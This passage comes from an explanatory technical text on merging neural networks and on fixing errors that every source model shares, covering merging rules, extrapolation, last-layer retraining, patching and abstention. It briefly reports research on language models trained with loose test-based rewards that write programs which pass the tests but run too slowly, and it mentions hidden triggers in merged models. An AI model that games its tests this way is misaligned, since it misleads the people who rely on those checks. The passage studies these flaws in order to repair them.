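If three models changed a parameter by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, a plain average moves it by 0.1. TIES leaves out the −0.5 and moves it by 0.4. But if two models changed it by 0.4 and 0.6, both methods move it by 0.5. TIES therefore preserves large changes that the models share, including those that encode a shared flaw.

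Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel (2021) introduced in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, gives each parameter more weight in the models whose predictions depend on it most. The weight F is the average squared slope of the log-probability of a label as the parameter changes, and the merged value is

(F0θ0 + F1θ1) / (F0 + F1).

Fisher merging averages the models' parameters, weighting each by its estimated Fisher information, F. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model with F = 9 and 0.6 in the other with F = 1, the merged value is 0.24, whereas a plain average would give 0.4. Matena and Raffel compute F using labels drawn from each model's own predictions rather than the correct answers, so a parameter can get a high weight because it supports a wrong answer.

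RegMean, from Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, works on one linear layer at a time. It takes the inputs Xi that the layer receives in each source model, and finds the weights whose outputs come closest to the source layers' outputs on those inputs. This is a least-squares problem with the solution

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ.

The formula fits the merged model to the source models' outputs, so where both models are wrong, a closer fit reproduces the error more closely. If the layer inputs are the same in every model, the formula reduces to a plain average of the weights. Two models fine-tuned on the same photographs have nearly the same layer inputs.

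The margin proof doesn't cover these rules, because it assumes one α for all parameters. Suppose a wrong class's lead over the right one is w1x1 + w2x2, and one model has weights (3, −1) while the other has (−1, 3). On the input (1, 1), both models give the wrong class a lead of 2, and so does their plain average. If Fisher merging counts each −1 nine times as heavily as the corresponding 3, the merged weights are (−0.6, −0.6), and the right class leads by 1.2. TIES, starting from pre-trained weights of zero and without trimming, keeps both 3s and raises the wrong class's lead to 6. Neither calculation depends on which class is right, so the same arithmetic could just as easily make a correct answer wrong.

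Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *RegMean++*, compared the rules on CLIP models fine-tuned for different image tasks. Their own variant, RegMean++, fits each layer to the inputs it will actually receive inside the merged network. They tested the merged models on the source models' tasks and on out-of-domain data, with these accuracies in percent:

| Merging rule | Smaller CLIP, source tasks | Smaller CLIP, out of domain | Larger CLIP, source tasks | Larger CLIP, out of domain |
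| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 70.2 | 50.6 | 82.7 | 67.9 |
| TIES | 73.0 | 51.7 | 84.7 | 68.3 |
| Fisher merging | 74.3 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 64.2 |
| RegMean | 84.6 | 48.3 | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| RegMean++ | 86.2 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 64.7 |

A better merging rule gains up to 16 points over plain averaging on the source tasks, where one model is already competent. Out of domain, the best gain is about one point, and RegMean does worse than plain averaging. Jin and colleagues found that RegMean beat the best individual language model on out-of-domain data, but that could come from combining answers that different source models had right. Arora and colleagues found that the choice of rule also made little difference to hidden triggers when the source models did the same job.

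### Choosing coefficients for each input

A single α has to suit every input, although one source model may be better on some images and the other on the rest. Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, choose α separately for each image, without labels or further training. Their method uses entropy, −Σ p ln p over a model's class probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. For each image x, DaWin does the following:

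1. Run both source models and compute their entropies, H0 and H1.
2. Set α(x) = e^(−H1) / (e^(−H0) + e^(−H1)), which favors the more confident model.
3. Merge the parameters with this α and run the merged model on the image.

For example, α is about 0.71 when H0 = 1.2 and H1 = 0.3. Building a new network for every image is slow, so Oh and colleagues sort the coefficients into a few groups and build one merged model per group. By default, they also adjust α using the models' average entropy over the whole test set.

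They tested this on a zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned version. These are average accuracies on the five ImageNet variants, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge with one α for all images | 51.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 |
| Pick the more confident model for each image | 52.9 | 64.9 | 74.7 |
| Mix the two models' outputs for each image | 52.7 | 64.9 | 75.1 |
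| DaWin | 54.4 | 66.9 | 76.0 |

DaWin gained about three points on the variants and lost up to half a point on ImageNet. Much of the gain may come from adapting to each variant rather than to each image. The single α in the first row was tuned on ordinary ImageNet images. When Oh and colleagues used the test labels to find the best fixed α for each variant, the smallest model averaged 55.0%, slightly higher than with DaWin. Sorting DaWin's coefficients into only three groups also barely lowered that model's accuracy.

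Mixing two source models can exceed the selection ceiling if their errors cancel, whereas picking one model per image never can. Suppose that, for a photograph of a bee, one model's logits are 5 for "fly", 4 for "bee" and 0 for "vase", while the other's are 1, 5 and 6. Both models are wrong, but a weighted average of their logits gives "bee" for any α between 0.2 and 0.8. This range differs between photographs, so choosing α for each image could repair joint errors that a fixed α misses.

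The table doesn't show that DaWin exceeded the ceiling. Choosing a model by confidence also falls short of the ceiling, because it often picks the wrong model.

Confidence is also a poor guide when both models are wrong. Oh and colleagues found that relative entropy tracked which model was closer to the right answer, except on images that both got wrong. On ImageNet-A, DaWin's merged models were more confident than either source even on those images. When the researchers used the true labels to set α for each image, the smallest model still reached only 60.6% on the variants. They didn't search for the best α on each image, so a higher score may be possible.

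Later methods mostly try to recover what separate specialists can already do. *SE-Merging* (2025) identifies which task an input belongs to and gives that task's vector more weight, again without training. *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (2026) reports 99.5% of the specialists' average accuracy on eight image tasks, with 1.4 times the parameters of one model. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) trains a small network to predict the coefficients and applies them only to layers where the models interfere strongly. These results leave little room for improvement over the specialists, but matching a specialist means keeping its errors. *ACE-Merging* (2026) adds that adjusting coefficients at test time makes a model slower to run or requires representative test data.

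### Going beyond the source models

Extrapolation, with α above 1, needs a difference between the two models. If a wrong class leads by m0 in the first model and by a smaller m1 in the second, the extrapolated output becomes right once

α > m0 / (m0 − m1).

With leads of 4 and 1, α has to exceed 1.33. With leads of 4 and 3, it has to exceed 4, and with a step that long, averaging parameters is much less likely to behave like averaging outputs. With equal leads, no α works.

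If every checkpoint has the flaw to the same degree, a developer can train a copy of one to show it more strongly, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original. Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic output from GPT-2 this way. This requires examples of the bad behaviour but not of the right answers, which may be harder to collect.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on programs that work on small inputs but run too slowly on large ones. They trained language models from the same starting checkpoint with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. The loose reward used only tests with small inputs, while the strict reward used all the tests. Models trained with either reward still wrote programs with this flaw, though to different degrees. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, 153 programs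 from the model with the loosest reward exceeded a time or memory limit, compared with 104 from the model with the strictest.

Extrapolating past the strict model reduced these failures further. On 141 problems that both models solved, the extrapolated model's programs at α = 2 ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict model's program took over a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

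Extrapolation removed the slow programs, but wrong answers replaced them, so the model was not right more often. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly level between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. At more extreme values it dropped, because the models increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a usable answer. The safe range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The set of solved problems did change with α. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value of α, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% at only some. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the researchers drew only ten programs per problem. A pool of five checkpoints, some of them extrapolated, had a 3.3% higher success rate than the best single checkpoint when each had 250 attempts. Zheng and colleagues chose that pool on the same problems they tested it on, so the reported gain is probably an overestimate.

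A related method subtracts from a model's activations instead of its weights. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) took the difference between the average activations for common and uncommon groups, such as blond women and blond men, and subtracted it while the model was running. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing group without training, but it requires examples labelled by group.

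### Retraining the last layer

A network can give the wrong answer even when its earlier layers detect the right evidence. In the example of bees at a feeder, the bees subtracted 1.5 from the margin of "hummingbird" over "bee", and the feeder added 4. Reducing the feeder's contribution to zero would leave a margin of −1.5, so the network would answer "bee" even if every source model had answered "hummingbird".

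Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the right evidence is present. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that a model must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

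| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognized the birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a picture were close to the sum of the logits for its bird alone and its background alone, much like the assumption in the feeder example.

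Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy is to freeze all the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures in which every combination of background and label is equally common. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so the new layer gives the background little weight. The fitting takes minutes on one graphics processor, and they report that the results matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests. Held-out pictures worked better for this step than reused training pictures.

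The contrast with merging is clearest on coloured digits. Ramé and colleagues merged 20 networks, and the result was only about 10% accurate when the colours were reversed. On a similar dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks that misclassified every image in the worst group, yet a new last layer could use the networks' features to classify the digits by shape almost as well as possible.

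Last-layer retraining fails when the earlier layers haven't kept the evidence it needs. In one experiment, every training picture paired an easy digit with a harder picture of a car or a truck, and either one was enough to determine the label. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can also discard useful evidence just before its last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several tests.

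The repair also lasts only as long as the new last layer is kept. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze networks trained on portraits and fitted new last layers on biased data. Worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 64.1% when they had first trained the earlier layers to separate the sexes less. After that training, a simple classifier could still tell men from women in those layers 72.2% of the time, down from 92.5%. Adapting a repaired model to a new task with biased data may therefore bring the old shortcut back.

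### Fine-tuning on the failing cases

When the features themselves are inadequate, more of the network has to change. PAINT, the method introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), fine-tunes a model on the task where it fails, then interpolates between the old and new weights. It sets the interpolation coefficient α using held-out data from both that task and one the model already does well.

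PAINT uses the same formula as WiSE-FT, but its fine-tuning data targets the failure. On a photograph of a lynx, "cat" might lead by 2 before fine-tuning and "lynx" by 3 afterwards. If the outputs are averaged, the error disappears for any α above 0.4. PAINT works because fine-tuning first creates a source model that gets the failing cases right, so the merge doesn't have to repair an error that both models make.

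PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks where the largest CLIP model tested did poorly, such as reading house numbers and recognizing traffic signs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. PAINT also helped against typographic attacks, in which writing on an object misleads CLIP about what the object is. After fine-tuning on artificial examples of these attacks, accuracy on real ones rose by 41 points.

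Interpolation is one way to protect the model's other abilities. Ilharco and colleagues got the same trade-offs by stopping fine-tuning early, penalizing movement away from the starting weights, or changing the training settings. But interpolation lets developers try many values of α without retraining.

When there are several failures to fix, the order of training and merging matters. Fine-tuning on all nine tasks together and then interpolating gave one model whose average score on old and new tasks was within half a point of the separate specialists. Fine-tuning nine copies separately and averaging them did worst, probably because each repair had only a small share of the merge. Patching one task after another scored between the two. For a smaller CLIP model, this sequential patching raised the average by 11 points, whereas fine-tuning in sequence without interpolation lowered it by 4.6.

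A patch can improve accuracy on cases outside its training data. When Ilharco and colleagues patched CLIP on half the classes in a set of satellite images, accuracy on the other half rose by 7.3 percentage points. Patching also worked better on larger models, whose weights moved less in fine-tuning. But these tasks had plenty of training images, and a rare class has few.

### Declining to answer

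When developers can't get enough examples, or the input lacks information that any model would need, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. This lowers its coverage, the share of inputs it answers itself.

A simple rule is to answer only when two models agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, both models are right on 751 and give the same wrong answer on 61. They agree on 812 images, so coverage is 81.2%, and accuracy on the answered images is 92.5%. The other 188 go to a human reviewer, although one of the models was right on 148 of them. The reviewer never sees the 61 same-answer errors, so overall accuracy cannot exceed 93.9% even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

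Requiring a minimum confidence has a similar weakness, because models can be confident about errors they share. Developers should also choose a new threshold after merging. DaWin's merged models were more confident than their sources on joint errors, so a threshold chosen for the sources would probably let more of those errors through.

When every model gives the same wrong answer, catching the error requires a rule based on the known weakness. Suppose that 1,000 night photographs include 500 cats and 10 lynxes, and that every model labels all the cats and 8 of the lynxes "cat". Referring every "cat" answer to a person catches the 8 errors, but the person must review 508 photographs and coverage falls to 49.2%. Referring only the photographs whose answer changes from "cat" to "lynx" after logit adjustment can narrow the search. If that selects 7 of the 8 mislabeled lynxes and 63 cats, the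 person reviews 70 photographs and coverage is 93%, with one lynx still missed. Developers can also use the reviewer's labels as new examples of the failing case in the next round of fine-tuning.
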